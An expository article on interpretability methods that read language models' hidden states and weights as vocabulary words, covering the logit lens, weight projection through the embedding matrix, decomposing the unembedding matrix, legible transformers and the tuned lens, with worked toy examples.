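# Interpreting language models in embedding space, without reference to their architecture

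## What does it mean to read a model's hidden states as words?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. In between, it computes only long lists of numbers. Training determines these numbers, and no engineer assigns them a meaning, so interpretability researchers try to find out what they encode. In one family of methods, a researcher stops the computation partway, takes the numbers at one point, and converts them into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Much of the appeal of these methods is that people can read the list without knowing anything about the network's parts.

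### From text to vectors and back

The vocabulary is a fixed list of items, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model can take in and put out nothing else. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers used for much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 items. A token is one occurrence of an item in a text, so "the cat saw the cat" contains two tokens of the item "cat". Many ordinary words are not items. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside language models, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The phrase "reading as words" is therefore slightly inaccurate, since some of the output is fragments of words.

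Write V for the number of vocabulary items and d for the length of the vectors that the model computes with. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600. The embedding matrix E has d rows and V columns, one column per item, and the model begins its work on a token by looking up that token's column. At the other end stands the unembedding matrix W_U, with V rows and d columns. Vectors are columns throughout, so W_U times a vector h of d numbers gives V scores, one for each item:

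scores = W_U h, and the score of item v is w_v · h,

where w_v is the row of W_U that belongs to v and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The usual name for these scores is logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results. Many models, GPT-2 among them, use one set of vectors at both ends. Their weights are "tied", and W_U is simply Eᵀ, the transpose of E.

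Between the two matrices come the layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. At every layer and every token position the model holds one vector of d numbers, the hidden state h. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it to what is already there. The running sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare to a memory that all layers share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole computation as one sum, leaving out the normalisation steps inside the layers:

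h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L).

Here h_0 is the embedding of the token, a_k is the update from attention in layer k, and m_k is the update from the feed-forward part of the same layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state, called the query, key and value. To calculate how much weight one position gives another, the head takes the dot product of the first position's query and the second's key, divides it by the square root of their length, and applies a softmax. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, and another matrix maps the result back to length d. In GPT-style models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. At the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in", the hidden state for "in" can therefore include information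 the model has computed at "Tower".

The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W_1 to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix W_2 to return to d numbers. With bias terms included, the result is W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2. We can think of the rows of W_1 as keys and the columns of W_2 as values. The better the hidden state matches a key, the more of the corresponding value enters the residual stream. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing and combining information, and MLPs with transforming it and often with retrieving facts. Keys and values are also vectors of d numbers, so researchers can try to read them as words too, without running the model.

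The final step, from hidden state to scores, takes place at every position, not just the last. Lincroft and colleagues found that this confused newcomers, who expected a single prediction at the end of the text. Because this step happens at every position, each cell in a grid of layers by positions holds a vector of the same length. A ten-token text in the largest GPT-2 has 480 hidden states, one after each layer at each position, and we could try to read any of them as words.

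### Two things called "embedding space"

The literature uses "embedding space" for two different spaces. Most authors mean the d-dimensional space of the vectors themselves, where "cat" is a point and a hidden state is another. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a V-dimensional space with one coordinate per vocabulary item, for which "vocabulary space" is a clearer name. In GPT-2, d is 1,600 and V is 50,257. The 2022 paper also writes hidden states as rows and the vocabulary size as e, so its product hE is Eᵀh in column notation.

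Converting d numbers to V scores adds no information and need not lose any. Dar and colleagues point out that if the embeddings span all d dimensions, a second matrix can recover the original vector exactly from the full list of scores. Information is lost when researchers shorten that list. Because 50,257 scores are too many to read, they sort them and interpret only the highest, perhaps the first ten or fifty. This short list is called the readout.

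### The logit lens

The simplest readout of a hidden state is the logit lens. A researcher runs the model on a text and saves the hidden state h_ℓ at some layer ℓ, well before the end. The next steps are the ones that the model normally carries out only after its last layer: the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and the multiplication by W_U. Sorting the scores gives the readout, and a softmax gives probabilities if anyone wants them:

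lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, tied weights and a vocabulary of four items. Ignoring normalisation for now, let the hidden state be h = (0.9, 0.5).

| Vocabulary item | Embedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 33.7% |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 | 38.1% |
| Paris | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 22.6% |
| run | (−1, 0) | −0.90 | 5.6% |

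"Dog" ranks first. All four embeddings have length 1, so the ranking depends only on direction, and h points closer to "dog" than to the other three. Normalising h by dividing it by its root-mean-square size (about 0.73) would raise the probability of "dog" to about 42% without changing the ranking.

The example also shows that the top-ranked word may reveal little about what went into a hidden state. In this vocabulary, the score of "dog" always equals 0.8 times the score of "cat" plus 0.6 times the score of "Paris". A hidden state that an earlier layer built from some "cat" and some "Paris", with nothing to do with dogs, would give the same readout. Real models have far more dimensions, but they also have many times more vocabulary items than dimensions, so their scores can't all vary independently either.

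Because updates add, their scores add too. Let the hidden state one layer earlier be (0.9, 0.1). Its readout puts "cat" first with 0.90 and "dog" second with 0.78. The layer then adds the update (0, 0.4), which contributes 0.24 to "dog", 0.40 to "Paris" and nothing to the other two words. "Dog" overtakes "cat", even though the update's own top word is "Paris". The top word for an update is the one whose score it raises most, which may not be the top word for the resulting hidden state.

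The readout depends on W_U as much as on h, and training produces both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from many stages of its training. The prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb. The same last-layer hidden state, taken from an early checkpoint, favours "is" when read with that checkpoint's unembedding matrix and "are" when read with the final checkpoint's matrix.

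### What the lens showed in GPT-2, and why it worked

The logit lens comes from a pseudonymous 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers already had probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states to detect a chosen property such as part of speech. In *Lenses*, a chapter of course notes, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) stress that a probe needs labels fixed in advance and separate training for each layer, while the logit lens needs neither because it uses the model's own output step.

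The post's author fed GPT-2 a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and tabulated the top item for every layer and position. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave items of roughly the right kind, and the candidates then improved, often coming close to the final output long before the last layer. After "an aut", some intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, while later ones ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", middle layers ranked "million" first and later ones ranked a comma first, although the real text continues with "billion". The readouts move towards the model's final prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

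The input was harder to find. After just the first layer, the readouts resembled the final output more than the input token. But further plots showed that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is low but far from random. In a text that repeated a phrase about the word "plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, yet the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The information must have been available somewhere before that, even though the top of the readout did not show it.

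*The Latin Substrate* (2026) notes that hidden states have the same shape in every layer, so they can all be multiplied by W_U, but this doesn't guarantee that the results will be meaningful. The residual connection gives a better reason to expect that they will be. A layer that adds only a little to the vector leaves most of it in place, so directions that W_U associates with particular words at the end have a fair chance of meaning something similar a few layers earlier. Dar and colleagues cite earlier findings that the last layers often hardly change the residual stream. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, may also favour many small updates over a few big ones.

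The logit lens is not guaranteed to work, because it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and training does not enforce this. A network could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer and undoing the rotation at the end. The logit lens would return nonsense for that network.

The assumption holds poorly in some places. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the logit lens as a standard readout with a well-documented failure in middle layers. Later methods transform the hidden state before applying the unembedding. The tuned lens adds a map (a matrix and an offset) for each layer and trains it to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, uses the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final-layer hidden states. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026)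 applies all three lenses to models that handle both text and images, and counts a reading as successful if the first token of an object's name ranks in the top ten. The logit lens remains in wide use because it takes almost no extra computation, but it is no longer the best available way to read a middle layer.

### Plausible, decodable, faithful

Before designing their tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. To see whether gender stereotypes turn up in the middle of a computation, one student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top choice was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about general trends from such findings,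 which don't necessarily show that the model first produced a stereotyped answer and then dropped it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output will sound plausible even if it has nothing to do with the model's decision. They argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

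A logit lens has an advantage over such a generator because nobody trained it to please a reader and its output is computed from the model's own numbers. If "steward" ranks high, the hidden state has a large dot product with the vector for "steward". This property is called decodability, which means that a stated procedure can recover the item from the vector. Decodability is weaker than faithfulness, because later layers may not use what the procedure recovers. Barez and colleagues make this point about the logit lens in particular. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats the lens as evidence about representation only, and adds experiments that change the hidden states and measure what happens.

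Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list. "Plasma" looks like an example of the second case.

To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, a researcher has to change that state during a run and see whether the output changes. In one *PatchLens* example, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the readout of the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that hidden state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state carried enough information to redirect the answer. The experiment does not show that the readout named this information correctly, because it copied the whole vector and not just the part that lines up with "France" or "Paris".

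An explanation's faithfulness is also a matter of degree, and no one can measure it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers have to rely on proxy tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. The thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem. A claim that a readout in vocabulary items is faithful should therefore state which test supports it.

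### Inside the model, but in its vocabulary

The usual model-agnostic explanation uses only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME, a well-known method, varies an input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. Such methods work on anything that returns an answer, including a commercial model whose weights are secret. But they can't establish which mechanism produced the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues argue about behavioural testing in general, because different internal computations can give the same output for every input in a finite test.

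Reading hidden states as words is agnostic to architecture in another, weaker sense. The researcher needs access to the hidden states and has to know where in the network to find them and which normalisation and unembedding matrix to use. But the result is a list of vocabulary items, which includes none of these architectural details. Circuit analysis, by contrast, explains a behaviour by a subgraph of attention heads, MLPs or finer units and the connections between them, so its result makes little sense to anyone who does not know what those parts are.

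Hidden states from two models may differ in length, and even at equal length their coordinates need not correspond. But their vocabulary scores correspond item by item if the models share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into vocabulary items. In 2022, Dar and colleagues therefore proposed a single space that depends only on the tokeniser, in which researchers could compare hidden states and weights from different transformers. They wrote that their findings show that "at least in part, we can abstract away model specifics".

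"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" (2022) sets aside biases and layer normalisation, and its framework in theory needs a model whose output step is linear, as it is in GPT-2. Factors outside the vocabulary might also be at work. If hidden states can be read as words in models generally, someone could explain what a model computes without mentioning attention heads, and could explain a model that has none in the same way. The paper's experiments could not settle whether this is possible, because they covered GPT-2 and BERT, which are both standard transformers.

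## Can a model's weights be read as words without running it?

To read a hidden state, a researcher has to run the model on a chosen text, and the result holds only for that text. The model's weights also contain many vectors of d numbers, and these stay the same for every input. If researchers could read these vectors as words, they might learn what a model does on inputs nobody thought to test, and they could study models too large for them to run. Dar and colleagues proposed a way to read every weight matrix in a transformer as words, building on two earlier results, one about the feed-forward part of each layer and one about attention.

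### Feed-forward values as groups of words

Write k_i for the i-th key (a row of W_1) and v_i for the i-th value (a column of W_2). Without biases, the feed-forward update to a hidden state h is

m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …, where m_i = σ(k_i · h).

The text changes a unit's coefficient m_i but not its value vector v_i. Because contributions to the scores add up, the unit adds m_i W_U v_i to the vocabulary scores. Sorting the entries of W_U v_i therefore gives the vocabulary items that the unit promotes most in any text where m_i is positive.

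Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether people can find patterns in these lists. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and about 36,000 value vectors, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer. Graduate students in natural language processing studied the top 30 items for each vector and noted any pattern that at least four items shared. The top items for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom".

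The students matched 37% of the top items in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM to some pattern. In a control using random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones, the figures were 16% and 22.7%. Training had clearly put something into the value vectors that people could recognise, especially patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top items in GPT-2 against 4% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think the students missed patterns because many items were rare words or fragments. But the students also made the opposite error, since they saw patterns in the lists from random vectors.

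But a layer always adds a sum of value vectors, and these sums were much harder to read than single vectors. When the students annotated complete feed-forward updates from GPT-2, they matched only 11.8% of the items to a pattern other than punctuation and common function words, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors.

### Attention as tables of word pairs

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with one or two layers of attention and no feed-forward part. They separated each attention head into two operations. The first determines how much each position attends to each other position, and depends on the query and key matrices only through their product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. The second determines what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to, and depends only on W_OV = W_O W_V, where W_V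 computes the value and W_O maps it back to length d.

In the first layer, apart from information about position, the hidden state is just the embedding of a token. The attention score between item a and item b is then e_aᵀ W_QK e_b, where e_a is the column of E for a. For all pairs together, this gives a table with V rows and V columns:

EᵀW_QK E (which items attend to which) and W_U W_OV E (which items raise the scores of which).

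With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest entries. Most heads in their one-layer models copied, meaning that attending to a word raised that word's score. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads according to a summary statistic.

Reading a head's weights as tables of words can also explain a model's mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model continue "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its first table links "in" and "at" to "keep", and its second links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither table involves all three words, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of their models.

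In the second layer, the hidden state includes the output of earlier heads, so the tables need an extra term for every path through those heads. Feed-forward layers make this harder because they are nonlinear. Dar and colleagues wanted tables for any layer of a full-size model.

### The right inverse

Their derivation needs one piece of algebra. Suppose E' is a matrix with V rows and d columns such that EE' = I, the d-by-d identity. E' is called a right inverse of E, and it exists whenever the embeddings span all d dimensions. For any two vectors x and y of length d,

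x · y = xᵀ(EE')y = (Eᵀx) · (E'y).

The inner product now has V terms instead of d, one for each vocabulary item. In a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2, Eᵀx is the list of scores the logit lens would give x without normalisation.

For a feed-forward key k and a hidden state h, the model computes k · h, which equals (E'k) · (Eᵀh). Each entry of E'k is therefore the weight on one vocabulary item's score in Eᵀh. If "coffee" has a high score in Eᵀh and a large weight in E'k, it pushes the unit towards firing.

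Attention scores involve two hidden states, so the same step applies twice. Transposing EE' = I gives E'ᵀEᵀ = I, and inserting these identities on either side of W_QK yields

h_aᵀ W_QK h_b = (Eᵀh_a)ᵀ (E' W_QK E'ᵀ) (Eᵀh_b).

The matrix in the middle has one entry for every pair of vocabulary items. For the second operation of a head, we want the scores of what it writes:

Eᵀ(W_OV h_b) = (Eᵀ W_OV E'ᵀ) (Eᵀh_b).

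This matrix converts a list of V scores at the attended position into a list of V scores to add at the current one.

| Weights | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | Eᵀv | Eᵀv |
| Feed-forward key k | E'k | Eᵀk |
| Query-key matrix W_QK | E' W_QK E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E |
| Value-output matrix W_OV | Eᵀ W_OV E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_OV E |

A head can also be split into smaller pieces. In GPT-2 medium, the 24-layer model that Dar and colleagues mostly use, d is 1,024 and each layer has 16 heads, so each head's W_QK is a sum of 64 outer products, each of one query vector and one key vector. W_OV splits the same way. Dar and colleagues call these vectors subheads, and they can be projected one at a time, like feed-forward keys and values.

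The algebra is exact, but it would be just as exact if E were full of random numbers, so it can't show that the entries of E'k mean anything. It shows only that if the vocabulary scores of hidden states are meaningful, then the weights can be described as operating on those scores. Whether those scores are meaningful is an empirical question.

### Why the transpose replaced the inverse

Because V is much larger than d, E has many right inverses. The usual choice is the pseudo-inverse, E⁺ = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹. Dar and colleagues used Eᵀ for interpretation instead, even though it is a right inverse only if EEᵀ = I. The four-item vocabulary of "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0.8, 0.6), "Paris" (0, 1) and "run" (−1, 0) gives

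EEᵀ = [[2.64, 0.48], [0.48, 1.36]],

which is not the identity, nor a multiple of it. Let the hidden state again be h = (0.9, 0.5), and let a key be k = (0.8, 0.6), the same vector as "dog". Their true inner product is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02.

| Vocabulary item | Score of h | Key through E⁺ | Key through Eᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| dog | 1.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
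| run | −0.90 | −0.24 | −0.80 |
| Inner product with h | | 1.02 | 2.76 |

The pseudo-inverse recovers 1.02, while the transpose gives 2.76. Their readouts also differ. After "dog", the pseudo-inverse ranks "Paris" second and the transpose ranks "cat" second.

The argument for the transpose is that people read only the largest of a projection's 50,257 entries. The pseudo-inverse gives the correct inner product when all the entries are used, but may not when only a few are kept. Dar and colleagues tested this by projecting 300 random vectors, keeping the 1,000 largest entries of each projection and comparing the resulting inner products with the true ones. The similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose also did better on short lists for real feed-forward values, while the two were close for hidden states. The order reversed for much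 longer lists. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse was erratic but mostly scored higher, and the transpose is recommended there because it is more predictable.

A simpler justification doesn't involve an inverse. A key is a detector, and we can find out what it detects by giving it the embedding of every vocabulary item. The responses are exactly the entries of Eᵀk. But a hidden state in layer 15 is no longer the embedding of a single item, so a key may respond to something that none of these V test inputs contains.

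With tied weights, the practical formulas for attention are also the same as those of Elhage and colleagues. The table for a head in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium uses the formula they derived for a first-layer head, but their derivation doesn't cover layers that deep. The right inverse is meant to justify this extension, but it doesn't appear in the final calculation.

### What the derivation drops

The framework ignores biases and layer normalisation. Biases are the lesser problem because, as Elhage and colleagues note, a model with biases is equivalent to one without them that has an extra coordinate always equal to one. Dar and colleagues argue that layer normalisation changes only a vector's size, not its direction. This is true of dividing by the vector's spread, but standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and both can change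 the direction. Researchers can merge these last two steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving only a scale that varies with the input. Dar and colleagues instead projected the raw weights and report that this worked well in practice.

The third simplification is to treat the output scores as a linear function of the final hidden state. The derivation therefore does not apply to BERT, which passes that state through a small nonlinear network before multiplying by the embeddings. GPT-2 has no such network, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from it.

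### What GPT-2's weights looked like

Dar and colleagues computed the value-output table for each of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads, picked some heads by hand and printed the 50 pairs with the largest entries for each. In layer 19, head 4 linked "realise", "colour", "organisation" and dozens of other British spellings to "Whilst". Head 13 of the same layer linked the first letter of a word to its last piece, such as "R" and "senal" for "arsenal". A head in layer 16 paired places, with "Chennai" and "Mumbai" near the top. Query-key tables also showed patterns, such as a head in GPT-2 large that paired "tonight" with the names of weekdays. Some of the lists leave out pairs of identical items, or include only pairs whose items both occur in a set of film reviews.

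These examples are hard to explain as luck, since fifty pairs drawn at random from 2.5 billion would not nearly all contain "Whilst". They show that some heads have tables with an obvious theme, but not how many do, because the authors chose the heads after looking at them and the paper gives no count of heads that had no obvious theme. Even the chosen lists contain odd pairs, such as "sidx" with "Dawson".

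*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) summarises a related warning from work on BERT's activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. When they repeated this for the same neurons with sentences from other datasets, the apparent meanings proved to be an "interpretability illusion". One cause they proposed is that nearby points in BERT's embedding space tend to have related meanings. If so, the top of a list can look coherent even when the neuron as a whole does not stand for the concept the list suggests. Weight readouts don't depend on a choice of dataset, which removes one source of the illusion. But they still rely on embeddings in which related words are similar, so a vector that happens to point towards a cluster of animals will produce a list of animals.

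Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 items of each feed-forward key with the top 100 items of its value. In GPT-2 medium, about 5% of the pairs, or some 4,900 of 98,304, shared at least 15% of their items. The paper prints a random sample of only these pairs, many of which had a common topic, such as media, months or organs.

Across all pairs, keys resembled their own values more than they resembled randomly chosen values from the same layer. Resemblance here is the number of items that two top-100 lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Matching query and key subheads also resembled each other more than random pairings did, as did matching value and output subheads. These comparisons are better evidence than the printed lists because they include every pair. They support the claim that the two halves of a unit are related, but don't show whether a person could say what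 relates them.

### Do active weights match the hidden state?

Dar and colleagues also checked their projections against a running model. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment analysis, and recorded the hidden state h after every layer at every token. For each hidden state, they found the m weight vectors in that layer with the largest coefficients, x_1 to x_m, and calculated

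R_k = (number of top-k items of h that are in the top k of at least one x_i) / k.

With k = 100, a score of 0.3 would mean that 30 of the hidden state's top 100 items also appear in the list of some active weight vector. The researchers measured this overlap separately for feed-forward keys, feed-forward values, and the value and output subheads of attention. For comparison, they replaced h with a random hidden state from the collection. The correct hidden state scored higher, and they conclude that the active weights mirror hidden states "at least to some extent". A variant that used the final layer's hidden state gave a similar result.

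This test is weaker than it looks, because we'd expect the lists to overlap more than chance even if E were a random matrix and the lists were gibberish. A feed-forward value with a large coefficient contributes a lot to the hidden state, so it raises the scores of its own top items there. A key with a large coefficient points in a similar direction to the layer's input. R_k shows that the projection preserves relations between vectors, which is necessary for the method to work. Repeating the test with a scrambled embedding matrix would have shown how much of the score was due to the words.

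Geva and colleagues found more direct evidence that value vectors do what their lists suggest. They increased the weights of just ten value vectors in GPT-2, which reduced the toxicity of its generated text by almost half.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Dar and colleagues' most interesting result is about changes in weights. They took the 12-layer GPT-2, added an output that classifies a film review as positive or negative, and trained the top three layers on IMDB. Then they subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the differences. They read both each vector and its negative, since a difference can point either way.

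They sampled four difference vectors for each layer and kind of weight and judged by eye how many were relevant to the task. All 12 vectors for feed-forward keys were relevant. One gave "amazing", "movies", "wonderful" and "love", and another gave "incompetence", "useless" and "pointless". The attention query, key and value matrices also showed sentiment words, but less regularly. For the attention key matrix, three of four vectors were relevant in layer 9 and two of four in layer 11. None of the 12 vectors for feed-forward values were relevant, nor were any of the 12 for W_O.

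The split is between weights that read from the residual stream and weights that write to it. Dar and colleagues call this curious but don't explain it. The way training works may partly explain it. A key affects the loss only through k · h, so a step of gradient descent changes k by some multiple of h. After many steps, the difference between the new key and the old one is roughly a weighted sum of hidden states from film reviews. The same holds for the rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V, since they also multiply hidden states. This would help explain why the differences read like film reviews. Feed-forward values and W_O multiply internal coefficients instead, and their changes follow the error signal passed back from the layers above.

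That doesn't explain why the changes in the writing weights were unreadable. The classifier's vector for "negative" was very readable ("lame", "incompetent", "bland"), so changes that pushed hidden states towards it should have been readable too. The samples are small, and the judges knew what they were looking for. At the least, the experiment shows that someone who did not know the training task could have guessed it from the keys but would have learned nothing about it from the values.

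### Taking the output matrix apart

More recent work has applied a similar idea to W_U alone. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. It gives d perpendicular directions r_i in the space of hidden states, each with a strength s_i and a list u_i of V numbers, such that

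W_U h = s_1 (r_1 · h) u_1 + s_2 (r_2 · h) u_2 + …

Since W_U r_i = s_i u_i, each list is what an unnormalised logit lens would return for the direction r_i. A five-line program can compute the lists from only the matrix and the tokeniser.

In the four-item vocabulary, r_1 is (0.95, 0.32) and r_2 is (−0.32, 0.95). The first direction scores "cat" and "dog" at 0.95 each, "Paris" at 0.32 and "run" at −0.95. The second scores "Paris" highest. But reversing the signs of both r_1 and u_1 gives an equally valid decomposition, in which "run" scores highest on the first direction. The five-line program prints only the highest-scoring entries, so it shows only one end of each direction, and an arbitrary choice of sign determines which end that is.

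Miyashita printed the top 20 items for each of the 30 strongest directions in three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. One list from GPT-OSS-120B contains "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries", and another contains "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction picks out English words spelled with the long s found in old books, such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur". Several lists from Qwen2.5-1.5B consist of Korean characters with no meaning in common.

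Miyashita measures a list's coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between the W_U rows of its top items. The old spellings score 0.88 and the Korean characters around 0.65. The "Colours" list scores only 0.10, although a person can easily see its theme. A high score means the items have similar rows in the output matrix, which can be due to spelling or script rather than meaning.

The decomposition also tests an assumption from 2022 that the transpose of W_U can replace an inverse. Multiplying by W_U and then by its transpose stretches a vector by s_i² along each r_i, so the assumption holds only if the strengths are fairly equal. The first strength is 1.90 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.82 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.92 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the stretches along the first two directions differ by factors of about 3.6, 15 and 35. The checks that Dar and colleagues made on GPT-2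 therefore don't necessarily apply to newer models, and they need repeating for any newer model whose weights are projected through the transpose.

Miyashita proposes the method as a safety check before release, because some of Qwen2.5-1.5B's lists contained words he judged unfit to print, both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The lists show that those words have related vectors in W_U, but not that the model is inclined to produce them, since a model that recognises and avoids offensive words would also need to represent them as a group. The method had a more testable success with GPT-OSS-120B, where a score derived from the decomposition picked out, without running the model, a vocabulary item already notorious among users as a "glitch token".

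### Models trained to have readable units

A developer can design a model so that its units have a clear meaning, instead of searching ordinary weights for readable vectors. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, by Mark Oskin, mentions two earlier attempts. Backpack models, from 2023, build each token's representation from vectors that a linear map turns into words. Bilinear MLPs, from 2025, remove the nonlinear function from the feed-forward part, so researchers can tell from the weights alone how its inputs interact.

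Oskin's own feed-forward layer computes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, A = σ(W_a h) and B = σ(W_b h), where σ is now the sigmoid function. It combines them entry by entry into A × B, which is high when both are high, and A × (1 − B), which is high when A is high and B is low. An ordinary matrix then writes the result to the residual stream. Attention values have the same form.

Such units are readable only if they are usually close to 0 or 1, so the training adds a penalty on v(1 − v) for each value v. The average penalty equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v, where μ is the mean of v. It is therefore zero both for a useful detector that switches between 0 and 1 and for a unit stuck at 0. At first, training produced stuck units because they were easier to reach. Setting a minimum variance for each unit solved the problem. In the final model, 78% of the feed-forward values in A and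 B and 50% of the attention value channels were close to 0 or 1 and varied with context, and the model's predictions were as good as those of a conventional model.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports that only about half of the feed-forward detectors write something that decodes to a recognisable category of vocabulary items, even in what seems to be the best possible case for reading weights as words. The concepts without a name were the abstract ones, which the model spread over many units. An attempt to tie what attention heads write to the vocabulary failed because the heads stopped responding to context and only promoted items that are common everywhere.

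A unit can thus have a clear function that doesn't correspond to any word. The projection itself also causes some of the difficulty. In the middle layers, multiplying a unit's output by W_U gave unreadable results, but the same outputs became easier to read after a tuned lens translated them into the final layer's coordinates.

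## Why do middle layers need translating before they can be read?

A tuned lens made the outputs of Oskin's middle-layer units easier to read without changing the units, so the outputs had been hard to read because of their coordinates. Hidden states have the same problem, since training does not force all layers to use the same coordinates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues call this representational drift in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that later layers can amplify and mix information as well as rotate it.

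In the four-item vocabulary, the logit lens reads the hidden state (0.9, 0.5) as "dog". Suppose a middle layer holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−0.5, 0.9), and the next layer rotates it back.

| Vocabulary item | Score of (−0.5, 0.9) | Score after undoing the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| dog | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| run | 0.50 | −0.90 |

The logit lens ranks "Paris" first, "run" second and "dog" third when applied to the rotated state, even though the model is about to output "dog". The readout alone doesn't reveal the error, since "Paris" is as plausible a word as "dog". The correct translation multiplies the state by A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which turns (x, y) into (y, −x). We know A here because we chose the rotation. In a real model, researchers have to estimate the translation, and they have found two main ways to do it.

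### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but much worse on several later open models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. When they ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on one passage, the lens's predictions made no sense before layer 21.

The logit lens is also biased. Averaged over a large text, it gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does and others less. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between the two averages with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, were only 0.0068 bits apart.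 A word may therefore climb the ranking from layer to layer because the lens's bias is shrinking, rather than because the model is refining its prediction.

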